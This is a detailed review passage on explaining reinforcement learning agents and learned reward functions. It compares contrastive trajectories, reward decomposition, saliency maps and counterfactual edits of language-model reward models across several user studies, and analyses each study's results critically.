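This happened in an earlier experiment by Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. One of their two test environments was the game Ms. Pac-Man, where an agent earned 1 for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and between 20 and 160 for eating a ghost. An agent trained on these rewards concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze has so many. So the researchers decided what each agent "preferred" by watching its actions and Q-values over several complete games. Participants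 who saw the bars were looking at the same kind of numbers the researchers had used to decide the correct answers.

Participants had to say which of two reward components an agent prioritized. Some saw video summaries and others saw still images with bars. For both formats, the scenes came either from a random sample or from HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects states where the choice of action matters most. After exclusions, 127 people took part in the highway experiment and 159 in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment.

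The bars significantly improved people's answers in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS improved the video summaries only in Ms. Pac-Man. It also seemed to help when an agent's preferences were close, as with a highway agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bars for HIGHLIGHTS scenes identified this agent's preference 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for bars with random scenes, 26 per cent for HIGHLIGHTS videos and 18 per cent for random videos. The confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap, so it is uncertain whether HIGHLIGHTS scenes were better than random ones when people saw bars.

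Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. In the highway task, the bars covered all five possible actions, so participants could compare the agent's choice with the alternatives. In Ms. Pac-Man, participants saw bars only for the action the agent chose, and the bars still helped. Much of the benefit may therefore come from naming the reward components and attaching numbers to them, rather than from comparing actions.

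### What does the driver care about?

Amitai and colleagues trained three highway agents, each with a different reward for changing lanes, driving fast and being in the right lane:

| Agent | Changing lanes | High speed | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

All three had a penalty of 3 for a collision. Participants saw four scenes for each agent, then judged which of two components mattered more in its reward function. They could go back to the explanations while answering.

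In the first study, each person saw only one type of explanation. The four groups saw summaries of the agent's behaviour, COViz, reward decomposition, or COViz and decomposition together. The researchers recruited 147 people and analysed the answers of 115, with 27 to 31 in each group. In the second study, 49 people used a different type of explanation for each agent, without the summaries. The table shows the average share of correct answers and participants' satisfaction with the explanations.

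| Explanation | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 | Satisfaction out of 7, study 1 | Satisfaction out of 7, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries alone | 0.31 | not tested | 5.4 | not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 | 4.9 | 5.16 |
| Reward decomposition | 0.45 | 0.48 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.63 | 5.29 | 5.04 |

The combination of COViz and reward decomposition was significantly better than either method alone in both studies (p < .001). The two methods did not differ significantly from each other (p = .22 and p = .064). The second study always presented the combination last, so practice may have contributed to its score, but this can't explain the result of the first study.

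#### How good is 0.42?

Amitai and colleagues write that each method alone led to better-than-random performance. The main text of their paper doesn't give the score expected from guessing, but it uses a coin toss for comparison in one place. If people chose between two answers, guessing would give an average score of 0.5, and people shown either method alone would have done worse than that.

Participants probably chose among three answers. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) write in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, an earlier and shorter report on these experiments, that participants could also say that the agent was indifferent. The 2022 survey offered the same option. Random guessing among three answers would score 0.33 on average, so people who saw only summaries did about as well as guessers, while those who saw COViz or the bars did somewhat better.

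But none of the three agents had equal rewards for two components, so "indifferent" was always wrong if the researchers marked answers against the rewards in the table. Someone who ignored that option and guessed at random between the other two would then have scored 0.5 on average, more than people achieved with COViz or decomposition alone. Only people shown the combination scored above both baselines.

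#### Did COViz beat the summaries?

The comparison between COViz and summaries comes closest to testing whether seeing the alternative path helps. The difference was 0.11, or about one more correct answer out of nine (three pairs of components for each of three agents).

Amitai and colleagues conclude that COViz is beneficial by itself, but they don't clearly report a test of COViz alone against the summaries. The only test against the summaries appears in a passage about the combination, with U = 607 and p = .002. These figures are inconsistent, because a U of 607 for two groups of 27 people would give a p-value below .0001. One of them may be a misprint or belong to another comparison. COViz may well have helped, but the published figures don't establish that it did.

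The researchers may also have added the comparison group, which saw summaries, after the other three. The shorter report mentions 90 participants in the first study and no summary group, and the other three groups in the full paper add up to 88. If they added the summary group later, participants were not randomly assigned to see summaries or COViz, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

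#### What made the combination better

The combined explanation contained more than the two separate ones, because it showed the videos and bars for both actions, while reward decomposition alone showed bars only for the action the agent chose. The improvement from 0.45 to 0.64 could have come from the videos, the second set of bars, or the two together. A group with two sets of bars and no videos would have helped to separate these possibilities.

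In either case, the extra material was contrastive. The best-performing group was the only one that could see both what the agent gave up and how much each component contributed to the choice. For the delivery robot, this group would see one video of it driving through the mud, with −4 and −3 beside it, and another of it driving around the mud, with −6 and 0 beside it.

In the first study, the combination helped most with an agent that the paper describes as liking lane changes best and the right lane second. These two preferences are hard to tell apart by watching the car, because it has to change lanes to reach the right lane. The paper calls this agent Agent 1, but the description matches Agent 3 in the paper's table of rewards.

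The researchers repeated the first study with scenes sampled at random from the agent's drives. When the scenes happened to be informative, all three types of explanation were useful and did not differ significantly. With less informative scenes, only the combination did better than chance. How useful COViz is therefore depends heavily on which scenes it shows, and bars can partly make up for a scene in which the two paths look alike.

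### What people liked and what they learned

In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first, although it had the lowest share of correct answers. The combination had the highest share, but 26 participants ranked it last. One of them found it "too confusing". Amitai and colleagues attribute the low ranking to mental overload and suggest letting people reveal the information gradually.

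Satisfaction scores were also a poor guide to how accurately people answered. In the first study, people were most satisfied with the summaries but gave the fewest correct answers with them, though none of the differences in satisfaction or confidence were significant. Septon and colleagues also found in 2022 that the bars improved people's answers but did not make them more satisfied or confident than people who watched selected videos.

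This makes it hard to interpret studies that ask people only which explanation they prefer. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which better helped them understand an agent. Some explanations compared the agent's choice only with the second-best action or policy, while others listed all the consequences. Participants preferred ample information and explanations of the agent's overall strategy, but participants in Amitai and colleagues' second study mostly ranked the fullest explanation last. Neither result shows which explanation would help someone predict or correct the agent.

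The gap between ratings and performance also appears outside contrastive explanations. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested a new way of summarising how several agents coordinate their tasks. The summaries helped people answer questions about the agents, but people rated them higher than the baseline only for completeness.

### When the contrast is a rule to remember

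Narayanan and colleagues' maze study used a memorised rule as the contrast. The rule was presented as the habits of a fictional player called Alice, who moves up in one half of a 20 × 20 grid and down in the other, and stays put if something blocks her way.

The researchers varied the size of both the complete decision trees and the contrastive ones, which referred to Alice wherever the agent followed her rule. Small trees had four or five end points and a depth of three, while large trees had nine or ten end points and a depth of five. For every policy, the researchers made a complete tree and a contrastive tree that each described it almost perfectly. Each participant used both types in all four combinations of size.

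The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions twice. The remaining 51 were probably better than average at reading such trees. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they expected few errors and used response time as the main measure.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Faster | Rated easier |
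|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 0.86 | 0.80 | No significant difference (p = .052) | Complete (p = .002) |
| Small | Large | 0.83 | 0.72 | Complete (p = .004) | Complete (p = .011) |
| Large | Small | 0.84 | 0.92 | No significant difference (p = .68) | No significant difference |
| Large | Large | 0.90 | 0.80 | Complete (p < .001) | No significant difference |

None of the differences in accuracy were significant. The contrastive tree did best when it was much smaller than the complete tree, which is when a contrast should save the most effort, but even then it only matched the complete tree on speed. Narayanan and colleagues think it might outperform a complete tree too large to fit comfortably on a screen.

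They suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind took effort. The difficulty was probably applying the rule after reading the tree rather than remembering it, since 98 per cent of participants answered a question about it correctly halfway through. COViz does not require this step because it shows both paths on the screen.

The researchers generated the agent's policies at random from logical rules, without training an agent to maximise anything. Participants could look up what the agent would do, but they had no reward function to infer.

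### Comparing whole plans

One way to avoid the problem of changing only a single action is to compare the agent's plan with another complete plan. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, did this for a mobile robot that crosses a building. The robot's planner minimises a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas.

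For each objective, the method looks for plans that improve on the robot's own plan by at least a set amount on that objective. Among these plans, it picks the best according to the remaining objectives. The resulting alternative is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other plan is better on one objective without being worse on another, so a robot with different priorities could sensibly choose it.

The method draws the alternative route on a map and fills in a template that lists what the robot would gain and lose. For example, a route might save five minutes but raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4. The text then states that the time saved is not worth the extra collisions. If no plan would improve an objective, the text states that the robot has already achieved the best possible value for it.

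For the delivery robot, the explanation would be that driving through the mud saves two actions, crosses one mud patch, and is not worth it. This is the inequality c ≥ 2 in words. The viewer doesn't have to notice the alternative or work out what the robot's choice implies about the trade-off. She still doesn't learn the exact penalty, because the text gives the amounts of time and mud but not their weights.

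Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether people could use these explanations to judge a robot's plan. Participants had to decide whether the plan was the best available one for a given set of preferences. The explanations significantly improved both their judgements and their confidence in them. Someone checking a reward function has a similar task, because she has to compare the agent's priorities with her own. But the method requires a designer to define each objective in terms people understand, and a learned reward function may not come with such definitions.

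Experiential Explanations, a method from Alabdulkarim (2022), also relate an agent's choice to sources of reward. The method trains additional models to predict how each source influences the agent in different states. In two studies, people who received these explanations predicted the agent's actions better than people who received other standard types of explanation.

### Comparing agents with different rewards

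Another option is to compare two agents. This could help someone choose between a cautious self-driving car and a fast one, or show a developer what changed after she adjusted the reward weights. However, two agents may act differently only because one is worse at the task.

Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to separate these causes. They collected disagreements in the same way as the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm, following each agent for up to ten steps. They counted a disagreement as a difference in preference only if both agents were confident in their choices, rated the starting state about equally, and gave similar ratings to the states they each ended up in. If one agent rated its end state much lower than the other rated its own, the method attributed the disagreement to ability.

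The researchers tested this on a car that has to merge into a lane occupied by another vehicle. They kept the reward weights of a cautious car fixed and trained others with a weight for progress between 1 and 4. With a weight of 1, the car merged behind the other vehicle, as the cautious car did, and the method classified none of the 1,490 disagreements between it and the cautious car as differences in preference. With higher weights, the car sped up and merged in front. At a weight of 4, the method classified 927 of 2,756 disagreements as differences in preference.

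Pairs of cars trained equally long on the same reward function still disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times. The method correctly attributed none of these disagreements to preference, and it did the same for cars with too little training. The large number of disagreements between equally trained cars is a problem for any explanation based on what an agent does, because a viewer who sees two paths may infer something about the reward function from a difference that arose by accident during training. COViz has the same weakness, since the agent's estimates determine which actions it ranks first and second.

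Gajcin and colleagues did not test their explanations on people. Their method's final output was a sentence listing which state features (coordinates, heading, speed and steering angle) one car prefers to be larger or smaller than the other car does. The sentence doesn't show the paths the method derived it from, so a reader would have to infer that the first car prefers to merge behind others.

### Unfamiliar situations

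*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) uses "counterfactual" in another sense. The method moves an agent to a place it would not normally reach and shows what it does next. The viewer sees one trajectory at a time, with no foil. The experiment is still useful here because it tests how much people learn from the choice of situations alone.

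The agent had learned to reach a goal from one room of a small four-room grid, and the researchers asked people how it would behave in other rooms. One group watched ten ordinary trajectories, another watched trajectories containing states where the agent's choice of action was most certain, and a third watched it start from places all over the grid. In the first task, people chose the agent's real behaviour from three videos. Those who had seen varied starting places were right 36 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for high-certainty states and 4 per cent for ordinary trajectories. Random guessing would have been right 33 per cent of the time, and each group had only ten people.

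The two low scores are more informative than the high one. The agent nearly always succeeded when it started in its usual room and usually failed when it started in the test room. One of the wrong videos showed it succeeding, and people who had only seen successes apparently expected more of them. Frost and colleagues report that many participants seemed to assume that an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Huang and colleagues found something similar with cars that merged in front of others.

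In the second task, people predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given place. The three groups were right 63, 64 and 69 per cent of the time, with no significant differences. Each agent in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If all the rooms came up equally often, someone who always predicted failure would have been right 75 per cent of the time.

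## Comparative studies: contrasts, feature attributions and stated weights

The experiments so far compared contrasts mostly with other ways of showing what an agent does. A developer with access to the reward function can also read out its weights, if it has any, or use feature attribution to find which parts of an input the reward depends on.

### How attribution works on a reward function

Michaud and colleagues used two attribution techniques. Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the reward with respect to every input, ∂R/∂(s, a, s′), where s is the state before action a and s′ is the state after it. For an image, this gives the rate at which the reward would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. An occlusion map uses larger changes. A program blurs one region of the image at a time and colours it according to how much the predicted reward changes. Blurring obscures an object's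 exact position, or its motion if the input consists of several successive frames.

The gradient suits small grids, where a single pixel can matter by itself, while occlusion suits video games, where an object covers many pixels. Michaud and colleagues also tried four other techniques, including Shapley values, and found that they performed poorly.

The delivery robot's reward, −1 × actions − 3 × mud, is a weighted sum of named features, and its gradient with respect to those features is (−1, −3) in every state. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) point out in *REVEALE* that the gradient of any reward of the form w · φ is w. For such rewards, attribution gives the same explanation as stating the weights, so Sanneman and Shah's objections to stated weights apply to both.

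Saliency maps usually show only the size of the gradient, which would be (1, 3) for the delivery robot. Four sets of weights fit these numbers, and in one of them the robot is penalized 1 for an action but rewarded 3 for driving through mud. With d features, up to 2ᵈ sets of weights fit.

### A penalty that needs two conditions

Attribution and contrast differ more when the reward is not a weighted sum. Suppose mud is harmless unless the robot is carrying something fragile. The reward for a step is then

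r = −1 − 3 × m × f

where m is 1 in mud and 0 elsewhere, and f is 1 for a fragile load and 0 for a sturdy one.

A step through mud with a sturdy load earns −1. If a program occludes the mud by setting m to 0, the reward is still −1, and there is no fragility to occlude, so the occlusion map is blank. The gradient does better, since it is zero for mud but −3 for fragility. On a dry step with a sturdy load, however, both gradients are zero. A neural network trained only on values of 0 or 1 for these inputs may also have misleading gradients, because training never constrained its output between those values.

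In mud with a fragile load, the reward is −4, and removing either the mud or the fragility raises it to −1. Each feature appears to add a penalty of 3, so a reader who sums them would expect a total penalty of 6. A well-trained robot might also rarely enter this state, so maps made from its ordinary behaviour might not include it.

A pair of trajectories can vary both features at once. Suppose the robot starts at a depot where it can pick up either a sturdy or a fragile package, then follow one of two six-action routes, one dry and one with a mud patch. The total reward is −6 for taking the sturdy package along the dry route and −9 for taking the fragile one through the mud. The difference shows a penalty of 3 that did not appear in the occlusion map.

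But the pair doesn't show whether the penalty is for mud, for fragile packages, for the combination, or partly for each. The occlusion result rules out a penalty for mud alone, because removing the mud made no difference with a sturdy load. A third trajectory, with the fragile package on the dry route, totals −6 and rules out a penalty for fragility alone.

Only two features vary in this example. Real trajectories can also differ in length, speed and distance to several objects, and a viewer may attribute the difference in reward to whichever of these she notices first. Wehner and colleagues' proximity criterion reduces this problem by favouring pairs of trajectories that are close together, but it can't always remove it, because a detour around mud usually takes extra actions too. Someone has to identify the possible causes, and the viewer then needs more pairs in which those causes vary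 separately.

The combination could also be its own feature. With an input for "mud and fragile load", the reward is again a weighted sum, and its gradient is −3 for that input and 0 for mud or fragility alone. However, a designer would only add this input if they suspected that the combination matters.

### Using saliency to find a flaw and made-up inputs to check it

Michaud and colleagues used attribution to form hypotheses, then tested them with inputs they designed. In the environment with the goal block, a correct reward function has to use the goal's location in the state before the move, because the agent then covers the goal. The saliency maps showed that the learned function depended almost entirely on the state after the move, so the researchers suspected that its output depended on whether any goal was still visible.

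The maps couldn't confirm the suspicion because they showed where the function was sensitive, not what it computed. Besides deleting the goal, the researchers added a second one. With two goals, the learned reward for reaching the first was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals, it was a large negative number. Like a contrastive example, each test compares two inputs that differ in one respect, but these inputs were single moves that might never occur in the environment.

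Their Atari experiments followed the same pattern. In Breakout, the learned reward depended most on the ball, while in Seaquest it depended most on the score display. This was because Seaquest updates the displayed score at the moment of the reward, so the network only had to detect that the digits had changed, whereas Breakout updates it one step later. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the predicted rewards for Breakout stayed the same and those for Seaquest became much noisier.

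The maps did not predict which reward function would train the better policy. They suggested that the Breakout function was sound and the Seaquest function was not. But without the score on screen, a policy trained on the learned Seaquest reward earned 540 points, 58 per cent of the 934 earned by a policy trained on the true reward. The corresponding figure for Breakout was 35 per cent. The comparison does not measure variation between training runs, so this order may be accidental.

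Michaud and colleagues note that attribution techniques treat all changes in output as equally important. Scaling up every reward changes the output but not the best policy, whereas swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states changes the output only slightly but can alter the policy substantially. Comparing two complete trajectories is more relevant to behaviour because it shows which one the reward function ranks higher.

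Research on agents supports using saliency maps to form hypotheses rather than to confirm or reject them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps of Atari agents and found that their explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They then tested such explanations by making counterfactual changes to the games, and concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only two earlier studies that moved towards a systematic, quantitative use of saliency in deep reinforcement learning.

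### Checking a learned reward with attributions

Mahmud and colleagues' method, REVEALE, uses attributions to correct a reward function as well as to inspect it. Their main example is a self-driving car that learns from data in which drivers always stop for people walking dogs. Rewards for stopping for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object would fit the data equally well. If the car learns the first reward, it may not stop for a dog on its own.

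As the researchers describe in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), the procedure is:

1. Learn a probability distribution over reward functions from pairs of trajectories in which one ranks above the other.
2. Take the most probable function and show a human tester its reward and attributions for a state from the training data.
3. If the tester rejects the explanation, show her the attributions of another plausible reward function for the same state and ask which is closer to the right reasoning.
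4. Rule out the reward functions that conflict with her answers, and repeat until the explanations pass every test.

A tester who inspects a scene with a person and a dog and sees a low weight for dogs has found the fault without having to imagine a dog on its own. With trajectory pairs, someone would have to think of showing a dog alone. This is an advantage of attribution, but it depends on the function having an input called "dog".

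Step 3 also uses a contrast, but between two explanations rather than two behaviours. For linear rewards, Mahmud and colleagues prove that each randomly generated pair of signed gradients halves the space of possible weights on average, so seven pairs would eliminate about 99 per cent of it. They acknowledge that real attributions may not be random in the way the proof assumes. They also show that one exact gradient from the tester would be enough. But the exact gradient of a linear reward is its weights, so a tester who could provide it wouldn't need the agent to learn them.

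The researchers tested the method in five simulated environments where the test situations differed from the training data. The table shows the average reward of the resulting policies when the feedback was a choice between two explanations.

| Environment | What the training data left unclear | Trajectory rankings only | With signed gradients | With unsigned saliency maps | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
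| WaterWorld | Whether water or its location is bad | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | Whether to stop for dogs alone | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | Whether lava is bad | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Route planning | Whether good phone coverage or accidents matter | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | Whether objects or their colours matter | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

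The saliency maps worked well where the only question was which feature mattered. In DogWalk, they showed that dogs were important but not whether stopping for them was good or bad, and the resulting policy did far worse than one learned with no explanations.

The comparison with trajectory rankings is less informative about contrasts in general. Extra rankings stopped helping after 128 trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for the others, because they came from the same source as the first ones and left out the same situations. A well-chosen pair of trajectories, with the car stopping for a lone dog in one and driving on in the other, could have filled that gap. Mahmud and colleagues report no human testers, and their proofs assume that all the feedback is correct, so their work does not show whether people can recognise the right attributions.

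### What people learn from attributions

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested attributions on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted its choice and then saw what it did. One group also saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

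The bars showed a reward decomposition for every possible action, with six components, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. The saliency maps showed how much each bar depended on properties of the objects. The researchers made these maps by changing one property at a time, for instance turning a friend into an enemy or a small fort into a big one.

At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The group that saw both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = .005). People who saw bars, with or without maps, scored higher than people who didn't (p = .012). The evidence for a corresponding difference with maps was weaker (p = .086).

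The two explanations also helped people notice different things. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen the maps. Half of all participants saw each explanation, so one would expect 23 and 7.5 by chance.

Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted penalties for hitting its allies even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned this during training, when it sometimes attacked at random. The reward function contained no such penalty for attacking enemies. The bars exposed a fault in the agent's predictions, but a reader who mistook them for the reward function would have wrongly concluded that it penalized these attacks.

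More explanation did not reliably lead to better predictions. At one decision, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong, apparently because they needed the maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered. At three others, people who saw both explanations did worst and those who saw neither did best. One participant with no explanation correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations hit the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

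*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports an earlier experiment in which people could match saliency maps to the right Pac-Man scenes, but the maps didn't help them predict the program's moves any better than plain screenshots did.

### Measuring whether someone understands a reward

Describing an agent and predicting it are different tasks, so the choice of test can determine which explanation looks best. Sanneman and Shah's 2021 proposal therefore combined four measures. Participants would describe in their own words what the robot optimizes for, pick the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several trajectories, and demonstrate the best trajectory.

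The first two measures divide the number of features and comparisons a person gets right by the number of distinct ones in either her answer or the true reward. If someone says that the delivery robot's reward depends on actions and mud, and that an action is worse than a mud patch, she has both features right and the comparison wrong. Her comparison and the true one both count towards the total, so she has two of four items right and scores 0.5.

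For her own demonstration, the score is

1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)) / R(ξ*)

where ξ* is the best trajectory and ξᴴ is hers. If the robot earns 26 for a delivery, the best route totals 20 and hers totals 19, she scores 0.95. The formula breaks down when the best total is negative. Without the delivery reward, the same routes total −6 and −7, and she scores 1.17, which is more than the score for a perfect answer.

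The proposal divides explanations into two types. The first gives features and weights, either in full, as a subset or combined into broader concepts. The second shows behaviour, and includes reward decomposition, summaries of important moments, and demonstrations of both the best and the worst trajectory. Showing the best and worst trajectories together is close to a contrastive example if they start in the same place. Sanneman and Shah predicted that features and weights would work better in simple environments and behaviour in complex ones. They also predicted that a second task, such as monitoring another robot, would reduce understanding without changing which type of explanation worked better.

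The experiment that followed, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), compared a broad range of these techniques in scenarios of varying complexity. According to Wehner and colleagues, it measured workload as well as effectiveness and covered only linear rewards. This restriction favours stated weights, because a linear reward always has weights to state. The study also can't show how people would do with a function like the conditional mud penalty, which no list of separate weights describes correctly.

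### A sentence, a demonstration or no guidance

Merker and colleagues (2026) compared naming a feature with showing behaviour in their study of the robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. They told all 12 participants that the robot should keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and people. Its earlier demonstrations had left one of these objectives unclear. Participants then moved the arm by hand to give corrective demonstrations, under three conditions in varying order:

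- With no guidance, the robot simply asked to be shown how to move the cup.
- In the rollout condition, it first carried out the movement that its learned reward favoured.
- In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about and asked the person to focus on it.

Every participant gave three demonstrations for each of two features, distance to people and distance to the laptop. The named feature was always the right one. For each condition, the researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed set of old ones, learned a reward function from them, and used the intended reward to evaluate the trajectories it scored highest.

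Performance improved by 0.021 after the explanation, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the rollout. Both differences from the explanation condition were significant (p < .001), although the improvement was only about 2 per cent of the range between the worst and best trajectories.

The improvement depended on how the robot learned from the demonstrations. Because it had asked about the laptop, it weighted the new demonstrations as more informative about the laptop than about everything else. Without this weighting, performance in the explanation condition fell by 0.017, much as it did in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ .183). They argue that only the explanation justifies the weighting, since without it the robot has no basis for inferring what the person was attending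 to. So the explanation was useful largely because it gave the robot a way to interpret the response, and the study is weaker evidence that the demonstrations themselves were better.

People's behaviour did change, however. Participants overwhelmingly reported emphasising the feature the robot named after hearing the explanation, but often misidentified the problem after watching the rollout. Their movements in the explanation condition also varied more in the other features, which suggests that they were concentrating on the named one.

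Participants interpreted the name "distance to the laptop" differently. Some took it to mean a safe working distance and moved closer than in the other conditions, while others kept the cup as far away as possible. The measure of success treated more distance as better, so demonstrations based on the first interpretation would score worse. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour to the name. Two trajectories, one near the laptop and one far from it, would also show the intended behaviour if the robot indicated which one its current reward function ranks higher.

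Workload scores were similar in all three conditions, at 25.6 after the explanation and about 28 in the other two. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred the rollout and two preferred no guidance. One who liked the rollout said it was easier to make a small change to an existing path, so she was using the robot's movement as a foil for her own. But no participant saw two alternatives and which one the robot preferred, so the study compares a name with a demonstration rather than with an explicit contrast.

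### When there is nothing to name

The rollout results illustrate why naming features can help. People who watch behaviour have to work out which aspect of it matters, and they often pick the wrong one. Words can also cover many situations at once. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) describes a system that guides people out of a burning building. It infers which dangers a person doesn't know about and searches for the most economical combination of ready-made phrases that covers them. "The center hallway is on fire" may overstate how far the fire has spread, but it corrects the person's valuation of dozens of locations and still leads her to the best exit.

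Explaining a reward function in words requires a set of phrases or named features. Tabrez and colleagues' system can't produce a message if none of its phrases covers the relevant places. Merker and colleagues' robot chose from a list of features that the researchers had written. In a simulation with eight candidate features, the language model GPT-5.2 removed irrelevant ones, such as the distance to a fork, but it couldn't add a feature missing from the list. A reward function that takes pixels as input has no such list. Michaud and colleagues' Seaquest reward function responded to changes in the score display, and a person had to look at the maps and put that into words.

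Developers can avoid the problem by building reward functions from understandable parts, for example as decision trees, but Wehner and colleagues note that this can reduce performance. Developers can also fit a simple model to a complicated reward function and explain the model instead. Michaud and colleagues object that the simple model may leave out the flaws that an inspection is supposed to find.

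*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027), a conference paper posted in August 2026, replaces the robot's sentence with an ordered pair of trajectories, which doesn't require naming features. Several people teach a household robot in turn, each without knowing what the others have taught. To avoid repetition, the robot shows the next teacher two trajectories and which one it already prefers. It picks a pair that fits its own beliefs and rules out as much as possible of what the teacher probably thinks it believes. Lee and colleagues' method similarly picks demonstrations that differ from a viewer's expectations.

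In an experiment, 101 people took turns with a simulated teacher to teach a robot. The robot's final reward was closer to the true one when it chose pairs in this way than when it showed no pairs or pairs that summarised its average belief. In the participants' own turns, the chosen pairs led to more improvement than no pairs, but not more than the summaries. This is evidence that people can use a contrast to find out what a robot has learned. It doesn't show that contrasts work better than names, because no group received an explanation in words, and the robot's reward was still a weighted sum of features.

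## Automatic tests on reward models for language models

A reward model for a language model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Because its input is text rather than a set of named features, people can't read its priorities from a list of weights. Contrastive examples still work, with the prompt as the shared starting point and an edited version of the response as the foil. Both responses are complete, which avoids the misleading comparisons that arise when an algorithm cuts trajectories short.

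Developers usually train these models on human choices between two responses. They use the model of noisy choice described earlier, which Bradley and Terry introduced in 1952. The probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so a single score has no clear meaning. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) therefore explains comparisons between responses instead of individual scores.

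### Counterfactuals and semifactuals

Their method starts with a prompt and two responses. The chosen response y₊ has the higher score and the rejected response y₋ has the lower one. A language model edits one of them, making the chosen response worse or the rejected response better, and the reward model scores the result. An edit that reverses the ranking is a counterfactual, and an edit that leaves the ranking as it was is a semifactual:

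| | Counterfactual | Semifactual |
|---|---|---|
| Edited chosen response y′₊ | r(x, y′₊) < r(x, y₋) | r(x, y′₊) ≥ r(x, y₋) |
| Edited rejected response y′₋ | r(x, y′₋) > r(x, y₊) | r(x, y′₋) ≤ r(x, y₊) |

A counterfactual shows a change that would have made the winning response lose, while a semifactual shows a change that would not have stopped it from winning.

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The chosen response is "Blot the stain, rinse it with cold water, then wash the shirt", with an invented score of 2.0. The rejected response is "Wash the shirt", with a score of 0.5. Three edits might give these results:

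| Edit | Attribute | New score | Score to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response recommends hot water | Correctness | 0.2 | 0.5 | Counterfactual |
| Chosen response begins with "Obviously" | Appropriateness | 1.6 | 0.5 | Semifactual |
| Rejected response adds "in cold water" | Informativeness | 1.1 | 2.0 | Semifactual |

A reader can infer that the water temperature matters more to this reward model than a slightly rude tone. But rudeness still lowered the score by 0.4, and the same edit would have reversed the ranking if the rejected response had scored 1.8. Whether an edit flips the ranking depends on the gap between the original scores as well as on the edit's effect, so the scores are more informative than the labels. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. An edit meant to worsen the chosen response also counts as a semifactual if it raises the score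 instead, although that result may be more revealing.

### How the edits are made

Jiang and colleagues use a list of 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, verbosity and whether the response avoids answering. They compiled the list by asking GPT-4o what might explain the scores in their test comparisons, then grouping its answers and comparing them with attributes from earlier research.

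For each attribute, GPT-4o identifies the relevant words in a response, then rewrites the response to make it better or worse on that attribute, focusing the changes on those words. Each comparison produces 30 edited responses, 15 for each original. The edits should change the outcome while staying close to the original, aims that resemble Wehner and colleagues' criteria of validity and proximity.

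The researchers tested the method on three small reward models and three datasets, with 150 comparisons from each dataset. It found at least one counterfactual for both the chosen and the rejected response in 80 per cent of comparisons from a dataset about helpfulness, 69 per cent from one about harmlessness, and 33 per cent from HelpSteer2, where responses are much longer. The best results from two other editing methods were 21, 26 and 4 per cent, respectively.

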